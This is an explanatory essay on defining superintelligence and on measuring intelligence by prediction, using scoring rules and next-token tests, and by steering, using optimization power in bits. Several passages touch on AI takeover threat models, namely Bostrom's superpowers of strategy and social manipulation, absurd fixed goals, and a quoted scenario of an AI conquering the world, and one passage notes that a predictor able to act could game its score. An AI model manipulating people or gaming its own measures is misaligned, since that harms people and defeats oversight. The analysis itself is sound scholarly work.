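# Measuring intelligence as prediction and steering, and defining superintelligence

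## The word superintelligence and the objection that it is too vague

Superintelligence usually means an intellect, most often an imagined machine, that far outperforms humans at almost every kind of mental work. Philosophers, computer scientists and company executives use the word when they argue about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading, and people who doubt their arguments often reply that the word is too vague. There are two common answers. Some writers propose to measure intelligence by how well a system predicts what will happen and how well it steers events towards the outcomes it prefers. Others drop the word and restate each claim in terms that can be checked. Both answers originate in a few short definitions.

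### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that man need ever make. He opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depended on building one early, and he thought it more probable than not that somebody would do so within the twentieth century.

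In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word superintelligence for an intellect that far outclasses even the ablest human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Later writers usually quote the definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In the longer passage, which *AI as IA* (2025) reproduces, Bostrom offered this definition tentatively. He declined to say how anyone would build such an intellect or whether it would be conscious, because his subject was its effects. He also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligence. *AI as IA* gives two examples, neither of which comes near the main definition: Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and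 AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi.

*Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, describes the three forms a superintelligence could take according to Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on jobs that divide into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that are beyond people in practice, much as human tasks are beyond other animals. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually lead to the others, so they differ in what each can do directly.

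In an intelligence explosion, as David Chalmers describes it in *The Singularity*, each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn. A take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, reports that Bostrom counted a take-off of minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. He modelled its speed as dI/dt = E/R, where I is the system's intelligence, E is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making the system smarter by further effort. (Bostrom calls E "optimization power", a phrase that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, uses instead for a measure of steering.) If the system does its own improving, E grows with I. With E = cI and R constant, intelligence grows exponentially at the rate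 c/R. If R also rises in proportion to I, because each gain makes the next one harder, growth is linear. So the case for a fast take-off depends on how R changes as I grows, and on intelligence being a quantity with a numerical value.

### Three objections that people run together

The complaint that the word "superintelligence" is too vague covers at least three objections, and answering one may not answer the others.

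People apply the word "superintelligence" to different things. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) observes that writers often use it interchangeably with "ultraintelligence" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with human breadth of ability). Microsoft uses "Humanist Superintelligence" for a system that goes far beyond human performance while staying "in service of people". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) remarks that this usage makes the choice between AGI and superintelligence a matter of one product's roadmap. The campaigners behind the "Statement on Superintelligence" of late 2025 want to prohibit something of the same name, but they mean something different by it, so a person could consistently sign their statement and buy Microsoft's product.

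Bostrom's own definitions set different standards. In 1998 he compared a superintelligence with the best human brains. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, noting that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". In the book he counts a collective as superintelligent if it vastly outstrips any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Current cognitive systems seem to include today's institutions, so a machine could meet the 1998 definition without meeting the book's.

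Loose usage does more damage within a single argument, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, accuses Bostrom of it. The essay finds three senses of "intelligence" in his book: the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks; a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness, something like IQ; and skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. It then asks how likely each step of Bostrom's argument is under each sense. The steps include his expectation that a superintelligence will acquire "superpowers" such as hacking, strategy and social manipulation, and the possibility that it will pursue an absurd goal such as making as many paperclips as it can.

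| Step in the argument | Intelligence as one general quantity | Intelligence as all human cognitive tasks | Intelligence as prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick take-off | Likely | Highly unlikely | Unclear |
| All the superpowers | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Unclear | Highly unlikely | Likely |
| Goals that stay fixed | Unclear | Unlikely | Likely |

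No column has "likely" all the way down, so on this reading the argument works only if the reader misses the changes of meaning. The entries are one essayist's judgements and are open to dispute. A commenter objected to the row on absurd goals, pointing out that people with a deep grasp of literature and moral philosophy have held appalling aims. A defender of Bostrom could also try to fill the last column by arguing that enough skill at prediction and planning would bring science, language and persuasion with it. That may be true, but it is a claim about how abilities go together, which no definition can establish.

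Some writers doubt that more evidence would help even then. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) takes an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie and applies it to AGI. Gallie held that competent users will always disagree over certain terms from politics, art and morality, because these terms mix description with appraisal. If a system meets one definition of AGI but not another, a more capable system need not end the disagreement. The same could well be true of "superintelligence", a term that carries at least as strong an appraisal.

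Even if everyone agreed on what to call intelligent, one could still object that intelligence is not a single quantity that can go up. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. They argue that there are a great many possible goals and environments, and that no list or weighting of them is the correct one. An investigator could sort all tasks into types, weight each type, test a system on everything and combine the results into a score of, say, 3.56, but another investigator with an equally plausible scheme would get a very different figure. Using humans as the standard doesn't help much either, since people fail at nearly everything in the deep sea or interstellar space and cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. *AI Must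 Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that a definition is not general if it takes humanity as its goal, and not feasible if it covers everything computable.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a graph of exponential growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis, and that if intelligences have no linear order, then whatever grows exponentially in an intelligence explosion is not intelligence. The variable *I* in Bostrom's equation, which stands for intelligence, would then have no value. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difficulty with the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, and ten people searching together would find it only a little sooner than one, but nobody knows what it would mean for a mind's quality to be ten times as high.

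Bostrom's definition withstands this objection better than the claim of an intelligence explosion does. A machine that beat every human in every domain would rank higher however the domains were weighted, so ranking it would not require a single scale. But Bostrom wrote "virtually all" domains "of interest", so someone still has to choose which failures to overlook. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the choice will matter, because they expect AI systems to keep combining superhuman strengths with odd weaknesses for as long as their architecture differs from ours. An explosion requires more than a ranking, because it involves a rate of growth. One commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* called the single quantity a red herring, because an AI could improve itself on several variables at once. That may be true, but anyone claiming an explosion then has to name the variables that rise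 together and reinforce one another. Critics such as Davis and Hanson have pressed this point by asking how the argument works without the word "intelligence".

The last objection is that the definition builds in power over the world. Good included all intellectual activities in his definition, counted machine design among them, and concluded that his machine would surpass us at machine design. This follows only because the definition already contains the conclusion, and it leaves open how large or how quick the improvements would be. The same thing can happen with Bostrom's superpowers, which also include technology research and economic productivity. If persuasion, strategy and making money are all domains of interest, then a superintelligence can outmanoeuvre people by definition, and we learn nothing about any machine that somebody might build from the statement that it can. Much of the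 evidence about actual machines comes from tests that an examiner can set and mark, and a high mark in mathematics does not give a machine money, a laboratory or loyal staff. A reader who accepts "superintelligence is coming" because of the marks may unknowingly accept that the machine will have these resources too. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to speak of capability and power.

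### Tabooing the word

When two people mean different things by a word, they can both stop using it and say what they mean in other words. This is called tabooing the word, after the party game Taboo, in which a player has to get a partner to say "baseball" without using "sport", "bat", "hit" or "pitch". Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, explains the method with the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if no one hears it. Albert says yes, because he doubts that the world changes when he looks away. Barry says no, because he thinks a sound has to be heard. Albert means vibrations in the air, and Barry means an experience in somebody's brain. Without the word "sound", they agree that the tree caused vibrations and that no one had the experience of hearing it.

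Muehlhauser then tabooed "intelligence". He started from seventy-one definitions collected by Shane Legg, an AI researcher. The features Legg found to recur in them combine into something like an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Muehlhauser objected that if Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he would be far more able to achieve his goals in many environments, but no one would call him more intelligent. He therefore divided the ability to optimize for one's goals across environments by the resources used. He called the result "efficient cross-domain optimization" and asked readers to substitute that phrase wherever he wrote "intelligence", even if they preferred another definition.

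This settles the dispute over usage, at least within one author's writing. It also partly separates intelligence from power, because money is now in the denominator of Muehlhauser's ratio. But someone who worries about what a machine might do to the world should worry about how much it achieves in total, and a wasteful system with vast resources may achieve more than an efficient one with few, even though the ratio would rank the efficient one higher. The new phrase is also no easier to measure than the old word. Muehlhauser did not explain how to add up optimization in chess, farming and diplomacy, or how to combine electricity, money and time into one total for resources, so the objection about a single quantity still stands.

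A harsher form of the exercise is to delete the word and see whether the sentence loses anything. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post by XiXiDu on the forum LessWrong, takes a sentence in which an AI conquers the world "by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" and shortens the phrase to "by inventing nanotechnology", which seems to lose nothing. Replacing "intelligence" with "magic" gives a sentence that fits the same outcomes, and the post concludes that "intelligence" explains nothing.

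The best reply came from a commenter, who argued that "The cheetah will win because it is fast" is a real explanation, since it rules out a head start and lazy competitors. "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" likewise rules out luck, larger numbers and better weapons. That seems right, and it shows that the deletion test rejects real explanations too. But another commenter pointed out a difference between the two cases. Anyone can count an army, whereas it is much harder to find out whether a general has tactical ability except by making him fight repeatedly. If sixteen generals with no special ability each fight four even battles, one will on average win all four (½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16) and may well attribute it to genius. Calling a general intelligent explains his victory only if there is some way to tell that he was intelligent apart from the victory itself.

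### Defining intelligence by the test

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone raised it about machines. One of their answers was the operational definition, which states a procedure for finding out whether a term applies. The classic example is Edwin G. Boring's remark that intelligence is what the tests test. Joseph Chen (2026) explains Boring's reasoning in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Each result reflects a common factor and an ability specific to that test, and Boring expected the specific abilities to cancel out when an examiner added up enough scores, leaving the common factor. He admitted that the definition was narrow and offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. The definition has worked tolerably well for humans, since test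 scores correlate with success at school, among other things.

The definition fails for other kinds of system, first because psychologists found the correlation in humans. Language models now score above the human average on IQ tests, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, but this does not show that the models can do whatever a person with the same score can do. Chen describes how a machine can score well without the breadth of ability that the score indicates in people. Researchers have built programs specifically to solve IQ problems, and a developer who wants a higher total can train a system on one subtest after another. The training data may also contain material similar to the test questions, and the data are now so large that this is hard to check. Someone could write a separate test for machines, but a score of 130 would then mean different things for a person and a program, so the scores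 could not be used to compare them, which was the purpose.

Even an IQ test with no leaked questions could not measure how far a superintelligence was above us, because an IQ score gives a person's position among other people. The scale usually has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If scores follow the normal curve, the highest scorer among eight billion people would be at about 195. There is no comparison an examiner could make that would correspond to a score of 300.

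### The forest fire

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares reply to this objection in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a real phenomenon can matter before anyone has defined it. A forest fire can burn people who don't understand its chemistry, and people made fire long before they understood combustion. As evidence that intelligence is a real phenomenon, they point out that over the last thirty years humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. They use "intelligence" as a label for whatever it is about human brains that lets us build particle accelerators and walk on the moon, which nobody yet understands well. They apply the label to capabilities, above all predicting and steering the world, and leave aside the inner processes that produce them. An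 AI that did world-class science thousands of times faster than people would have enormous effects even if a critic could show that it was "not truly intelligent".

This is a convincing defence of using the word. Requiring a finished definition before anyone may discuss a danger would have ruled out many useful warnings, including warnings about fire. But the defence does not support any particular claim made with the word. A villager who knows no chemistry can point at a fire and see that it is hot, but to predict that it will cross the ridge by nightfall, he needs to know about wind, slope and dry timber. A claim about a fast take-off is also a prediction about speed and needs evidence of its own, and no one has yet observed a superintelligence.

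The comparison with chimpanzees has a similar limit. It shows that a difference between minds can have huge consequences, but not that the difference is a single quantity, or that other minds could have more of it than we do, as we have more than chimpanzees. Two commenters on *The Futility of Intelligence* argued about this. One said that a dog would make a terrible general even if someone read it Clausewitz, that a person of very low IQ would also do badly, and that he expected what holds up to an IQ of 100 to hold above it. The other answered that the studies linking IQ to success in life draw mostly on the middle of the range, and that data are scarce at the upper end, where the argument applies. Neither could settle the question, and the word intelligence didn't help them do so. The Nobel Prizes are also awkward evidence for a claim about single minds, because the winners worked with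 colleagues, instruments and libraries, and belonged to the scientific community, which Bostrom refused to count as an intellect in 1998.

### Three questions for any proposal

A proposal for measuring intelligence, or for doing without the word, ought to be able to answer three questions.

An examiner can already give a language model an IQ test, but Muehlhauser's ratio cannot be measured on a real system. Bostrom's definition can be measured only in part, because one can compare a machine with people in many domains but must first decide which domains count.

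A measure of intelligence should be able to rank systems above human level, which IQ tests cannot do. Bostrom's definition does a little better because it separates superintelligences from everything else. But it gives no way to tell which of two superintelligences is more intelligent, or how much further a system that has just surpassed humans could improve. Discussing an intelligence explosion requires a measure that can make these comparisons.

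A higher IQ score roughly predicts what a schoolchild can do in the world, but a higher score may not predict what a machine can do. If a definition lists every worldly success among its domains, a high score implies success by definition, and we learn nothing from it. The score has to be measured separately from the success it is supposed to predict, just as anyone can time a cheetah before a race.

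## Scoring a mind by its predictions

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* (2025), another page accompanying their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting and steering. They compare intelligence to an engine, which can be a rocket engine or a hamster's muscles as long as it turns another form of energy into motion. Defining intelligence by the work it does requires a way to measure that work. Prediction is easier to score than steering, and statisticians have had a way to score it since the 1950s.

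### Why the logarithm

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky will be blue tomorrow and a 20% chance that it will be grey. The obvious way to score the forecast is to award points equal to the number the forecaster gave the colour that appears. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a researcher who trains an AI this way. If nothing limits the numbers, the AI soon gives an astronomically large one to every possibility. If the numbers must add up to 100%, the AI puts all 100% on the most likely answer.

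Answering 100% blue scores 1 on eight days in ten and 0 on the other two, an average of 0.80. The honest answer, 80% blue and 20% grey, averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the last term, but the honest answer scores lower either way.) A report of *p* for blue averages 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which rises until *p* reaches 1, so exaggerating always raises the average score.

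Scoring a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened removes the incentive to exaggerate. Base-2 logarithms give scores in bits. A forecaster who gave 50% to what happened scores −1, one who gave 25% scores −2, and one who was certain and right scores 0. The honest report of 80% now averages 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72 bits. A report of 90% averages −0.79. A report of 100% averages minus infinity, because the sky is grey on two days in ten and the forecaster gave grey no chance. For any true probability *q*, a report of *p* averages *q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). The slope of this average with respect to *p* is proportional to *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is below *q*, zero when they are equal and negative when *p* is above *q*, so the average is highest when the forecaster reports *q*.

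Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the logarithmic rule to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, who later wrote about the ultraintelligent machine. The best known of the other strictly proper rules is the Brier score, from 1950. The penalty for a forecast of *p* is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When the true probability is *q*, the average penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is also smallest when *p* equals *q*.

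| Report, when the true probability is 80% | Raw probability (higher is better) | Log score in bits (higher is better) | Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.76 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.72 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.79 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.80 | −∞ | 0.20 |

So singling out the logarithm takes a further property, and Yudkowsky and Soares choose additivity. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a blue sky and, if it is blue, 90% to dry ground. The sky turns out blue and the ground dry. If the examiner treats this as one question with four possible answers, the forecaster gave the right one 72%, which scores −0.47 bits. If the examiner asks about the sky and then the ground, the scores are −0.32 and −0.15, which add up to the same −0.47.

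Unlike the log score, the Brier score can depend on how the examiner divides the questions, and this can change who wins. Suppose Anna gives 60% to blue and 60% to dry, Ben gives 90% to blue and 45% to dry, and both treat colour and ground as independent. The day is blue and dry. On the log score, Ben wins −1.30 to −1.47 however the questions are divided. The Brier penalty adds up the squared errors on all the possible answers. Ben wins 0.625 to 0.64 if colour and ground are two separate questions, but Anna wins 0.55 to 0.60 if they are combined into one four-way question.

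Another argument for the log score relies on what statisticians call locality, the requirement that a score depend only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, not on how the rest was divided among the other outcomes. (On a yes-or-no question, every rule meets this requirement because one probability fixes the other.) Waghmare and Ziegel report a 1979 result that the log score is the only differentiable proper rule that is local. Benedetti's *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification* (2010) derives the log score from additivity, locality and strict propriety.

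Additivity is a desirable property in a measure of minds, because there is no correct way to divide the world into questions. But it seems too strong to say, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that there is, roughly speaking, only one really good way to evaluate predictions. The log score gives no credit for near misses, so a forecaster who was almost sure of 20 degrees may score as badly when the temperature is 21 as when it is 35. Meteorologists therefore tend to score forecasts of such quantities with a different proper rule that rewards closeness. Forecasting tournaments, which AI systems have also entered, differ in their choice of rule, with Metaculus using the log score and Good Judgment Open using the Brier score.

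Every proper scoring rule puts a perfect forecaster first, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose a river has a 1% chance of flooding each year. Anna puts the chance at 0.0001% and Ben puts it at 10%. Ben does better on the log score, falling short of the best possible forecast by 0.10 bits a year to Anna's 0.12. Anna does far better on the Brier score, because 0.0001% is much nearer to 1% than 10% is. Who is more useful depends on the decision. A town that would build a wall against any risk above 0.1% would do better to follow Ben, while a club that would move its picnic for any risk above 5% would do better to follow Anna. All real forecasters are imperfect, so anyone who says that one mind predicts better than another may need to specify the rule.

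### Do good predictors agree?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two minds with the same starting information tend towards the same predictions as they get better at predicting, because there is only one reality to check against. Their example is an AI that learns to predict the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky. Any method that works will predict blue, grey or black, not plaid. They contrast this with steering, where two equally skilled generals may want opposite things.

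Sound mathematics supports the claim. A forecaster's average shortfall from the best possible log score measures how far the forecaster's probabilities are from the right ones. Two forecasters with very small shortfalls must therefore give similar probabilities for most of the examiner's questions. Yudkowsky and Soares also limit the claim to systems that become competent, and say there are many more ways to fail.

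The condition that forecasters have "the same starting information" matters a great deal, however. Waghmare and Ziegel state a theorem that under a strictly proper rule, the best forecast is the probability of the outcome given what the forecaster knows. A sailor with a barometer and a sailor without one can therefore each make the best possible forecast and still disagree about tomorrow's storm. No two people have ever had the same information, nor have a person and a language model.

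Chance also limits the score. The best possible average on tosses of a fair coin is −1 bit, which anyone can get by saying 50% every time. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has what statisticians call perfect reliability, because the stated probability matches how often it rains, but no resolution, because the forecast is the same on wet and dry days. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended this split from yes-or-no questions to questions with any finite number of answers. More intelligence can improve both reliability and resolution, but only until the forecaster has used everything that can be learned from the available information.

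Unlike an IQ test, the log score can rank systems above human level. But the average log score can never rise above zero, and on many questions the best achievable average is well below zero. So it cannot be the quantity that grows exponentially in an intelligence explosion. A small improvement in it may still be very valuable, just as a slight edge over a casino can earn a gambler a lot of money.

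The agreement also holds only for questions like the ones the examiner asks. A forecaster could be perfect on 999 questions in a thousand and, on the last, give what happened about a thousandth of the right probability. That mistake loses 10 bits, but the average shortfall is still only 0.01 bits. Two forecasters with excellent records could therefore disagree completely about a very rare kind of event, such as the arrival of a superintelligence.

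### The stock market and the next word

A system can predict very well without being generally intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares give the stock market as an example. Today's price of a Microsoft share is a decent guide to tomorrow's, and a high price just before the company reports its results suggests that the report will be good. Anyone who sees an error in a price can make money by trading on it, and the trade helps to correct the price. Some people do beat the market on a particular company, as Warren Buffett did when he invested in Bank of America during its troubles in 2011 and made twelve billion dollars in six years. But someone who knew better than the market about most shares would get rich extremely fast, and since nobody does, Yudkowsky and Soares infer that almost nobody knows better.

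This evidence shows that the market is hard to beat, but it doesn't measure the market's accuracy, which could still be poor in absolute terms. Yudkowsky and Soares note that today's price leaves it uncertain whether tomorrow's will be higher or lower. The market also makes no predictions about most subjects, and traders do much of the thinking behind its prices. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the market is narrow, and use it to show that something can predict without resembling a brain.

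Language models are a closer case, because developers train them on the log score itself. A model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model to raise the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (December 2022) compared models with people at this task in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*.

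Shlegeris and colleagues had sixty people play a game in which they read a passage taken from the web, guessed the next token, saw the answer and guessed again. The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a large model that OpenAI released in 2020, was right 56% of the time. A model with 125 million parameters, tiny even then, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may come from the odd way models split words into tokens, and it narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

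Counting correct guesses ignores the probabilities people assign, so Shlegeris and colleagues also tried to estimate people's log score. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 players instead saw a passage with two possible next tokens, one real and one written by a small model, GPT-2 small. They chose one of eleven probabilities that the first token was the real one. From 1,640 such answers, the researchers estimated that people did worse than GPT-2 small. This result is less certain than the first, because some players found the scoring hard to understand and people are bad at putting numbers on their confidence, which the log score penalizes heavily. Still, people did worse than the models in both experiments. Those models are now old, and a newer one trained for the same task would presumably outperform people by more.

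People still wrote much better prose than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to estimate how likely each plausible one is. They note that prediction also benefits from knowledge that has no bearing on whether a text makes sense, such as how often a rare surname occurs. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model could beat people at this task and still be poor at planning, and that part of its lead may come from storing more general knowledge than a person can.

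If skill at prediction were all there is to intelligence, and web text were a fair sample of questions, GPT-2 would have been more intelligent than its makers. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably reply that web text is one domain among many, and that steering counts too. But this reply brings back Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection from the previous section. The log score turns answers into a number, but an examiner still has to decide which questions to ask and how much weight to give each.

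### Predictors that have to act

Prediction and steering can be defined separately, but they are also harder to separate in a machine. A forecaster who has used all the available information can improve only by getting more, which takes action. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of predicting a part of the physical world that nobody yet understands. The predictor may have to invent a theory, design an experiment, discover halfway through building the apparatus that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next requires some strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can make a superintelligence safe by building one that only predicts.

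The next-token results suggest that this argument applies to some predictions more than others. GPT-3 became better than people at predicting the next token without running any experiments, because people had already run them and written about the results. A machine that chooses its next thought well is planning in a sense, but it need not have goals for anything outside itself. The argument is much stronger for questions whose answers nobody has written down, such as how an untested drug affects the liver. Someone has to run the test. A human chemist could do it, but if the chemist always follows a machine's advice about which test to run, the machine is doing a good deal of steering.

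A predictor that can act can also raise its score by making the world easier to predict. Chen discusses a version of this problem in connection with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that brains work to minimise surprise. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of an event's probability, which is the log score with its sign reversed. Nothing surprising happens in a dark, silent room, so an animal that cared only about avoiding surprise would have no reason to leave one. The log score therefore measures skill only if someone other than the forecaster chooses the questions.

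### Prediction and benefit

In a January 2026 paper, Chen defends prediction as the basis of a universal definition of intelligence that would allow fair comparison between people and machines. Chen takes four tests of a good definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A definition should stay reasonably close to what people already mean by the word, be exact, help scientists find laws and make measurements, and be as simple as the other three tests allow.

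Chen applies these tests to six definitions, including the one based on IQ scores. Defining intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems is close to what AI developers measure with their benchmarks, but "complex" has no exact meaning, since what is hard for a person may be easy for a machine. A man inside a powerful robot could also solve many more problems than he could outside it, without being any cleverer. The ability to gain rewards is hard to score when children can have one marshmallow now or more later. If the examiner counts the reward at each moment, the greedy child looks more intelligent, and if only the final total counts, the examiner can't tell foresight from luck. Adaptation to the environment is a popular definition with experts, but it includes viruses and tardigrades. Efficiency at learning implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up, because children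 learn some things faster than adults.

Chen prefers prediction to these because it is simple, easy to test, and helps explain why the other abilities go together, but does not think it is enough. If two people both expect rain and only one takes an umbrella, a definition based on prediction alone rates them equally. It also counts a weather-forecasting system as intelligent. Chen therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The prediction may be slow and deliberate, as in planning a journey, or quick, as in jumping out of the way of a truck. Benefiting from it involves thinking of possible actions and judging which outcome would be best. For example, an examiner could test a laundry robot by putting it in a simulated world, asking when it expects rain, and measuring how wet the clothes are at the end of the day.

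Without running such a test, Chen concludes that current commercial AI agents are not intelligent because they lack both deliberate prediction and the capacity to benefit. That is hard to reconcile with agents that plan and revise their plans as results come in. The definition also has no rule for combining its two parts, so it cannot rank an accurate forecaster who gains little against a poor forecaster who gains a lot.

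Muehlhauser's older objection about wealth also applies to the second half. In one of Chen's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves the olive presses in advance, rents them out at harvest time and makes a fortune. Chen counts her as the more intelligent, but she needed money or credit to reserve the presses. Even in the laundry test, the wetness of the clothes measures benefit only because the examiner decided that the robot should want them dry.

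## Measuring steering in bits

Measuring how well a laundry robot steered requires knowing what it was trying to do. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed using the system's own preferences as the goal. He asked what share of possible outcomes are at least as good, by those preferences, as the actual outcome. He called the result optimization power and expressed it in bits.

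To apply the measure, an examiner lists the possible outcomes, ranks them by the system's preferences, and counts those that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved. Dividing by the number of all outcomes gives a share, and the optimization power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

A system that gets its second choice out of eight has hit a target covering two-eighths of the possibilities, which is 2 bits. Getting its first choice would be 3 bits, and getting its last would be 0, because all eight outcomes are at least as good as the last one.

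Suppose a thief opens a lock that has a million settings, only one of which works. He has hit a target of one in a million, which is about 20 bits. Each further bit means a target half the size. Yudkowsky used logarithms because the raw fractions soon become too small to handle. A Toyota Corolla contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, as he pointed out in an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008), and hardly any arrangement of them would run. Logarithms also let us add the scores of independent achievements, as in the log score. Opening two such locks is a one-in-a-trillion result and scores about 40 bits.

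The formula doesn't refer to people, so unlike an IQ score, it can rank systems above human level. But each task has a ceiling. With eight outcomes, no system can score more than 3 bits, and two systems that always get their first choice will tie, even if they would score very differently on a harder task. The unit also affects the shape of an intelligence explosion on a graph. If a system hits a target ten times smaller every year, its score rises linearly, by about 3.3 bits a year, while the size of the target falls exponentially. Going from 20 bits to 40 doubles the score but means hitting a target about a million times smaller.

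### Which outcomes to count

The thief's 20 bits come from counting settings. If the examiner counts only two outcomes, "open" and "closed", then half of them are at least as good as the one he achieved, and the same act is worth 1 bit. The score can also be high when the task is easy. Opening a lock with a trillion settings would score 40 bits, even for someone who read the right setting off the door. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the figure seemed to depend more on the size of the problem space than on anything else.

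The best answer is to weight each outcome by how probable it would have been if nothing had been steering, instead of counting all outcomes equally. Yudkowsky mentions such a baseline, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of ways to define the quantity, builds it into the formula. A score of 2 bits then means there was a one-in-four chance of doing as well without steering. This removes the discrepancy between 20 bits and 1 bit, because someone who turns the dial at random will open the lock one time in a million, however the examiner labels the outcomes.

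But the examiner now has to say what would have happened by default, and the thief's score depends on the answer. (The second row assumes that a burglar tries a new setting every three seconds for ten hours.)

| What happens by default | Chance that the lock opens | Bits for opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries one random setting | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Someone tries 12,000 settings in a night | 1 in 83 | 6 |
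| Someone reads the code on the door | Certain | 0 |
| Nobody touches the lock | None | Infinite |

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default is basically the entire problem. A good measure should reflect that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, but working out how likely a taco is in each place requires already knowing what makes the task easy or hard. The rules of a card game or the mechanism of a lock may supply a natural default. It is much less clear what a company would do if nothing steered it, since companies consist of people who steer.

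People also count their own abilities as part of the default without noticing. Yudkowsky observed that people give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if no chimpanzee could find it. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress. They were comparing the machines with what anyone could do, while his formula uses random noise as the baseline.

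### Finding out what a system wants

Choosing the preferences after seeing the outcome makes it easy to inflate the measurement. Suppose someone flips a coin thirty times and gets a jumble of heads and tails. Anyone who then claims that a mind wanted exactly that sequence would credit it with 30 bits of steering, because the sequence had a one in 2³⁰ chance of occurring. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a comment on *Optimization* that without some limit on the possible preferences, one could explain any behaviour as the optimization of something.

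Yudkowsky's solution is to count the bits needed to state the goal. Imagine describing what happened to someone else in as few bits as possible. Saying what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, adds to the message, but it may shorten the rest by letting the receiver predict most of it. We should suppose there is a mind only if doing so makes the whole message shorter. The jumbled sequence takes 30 bits to describe, and so does the supposed desire for it, so the message gets no shorter. A man who opens ten locks in a row has produced 200 bits, but a receiver who knows the locks can predict all of them from a few words about his wanting to get in. Thirty heads in a row would be a simple goal, but "the coin always lands heads" is just as short as "the coin wants to land heads" and predicts just as much.

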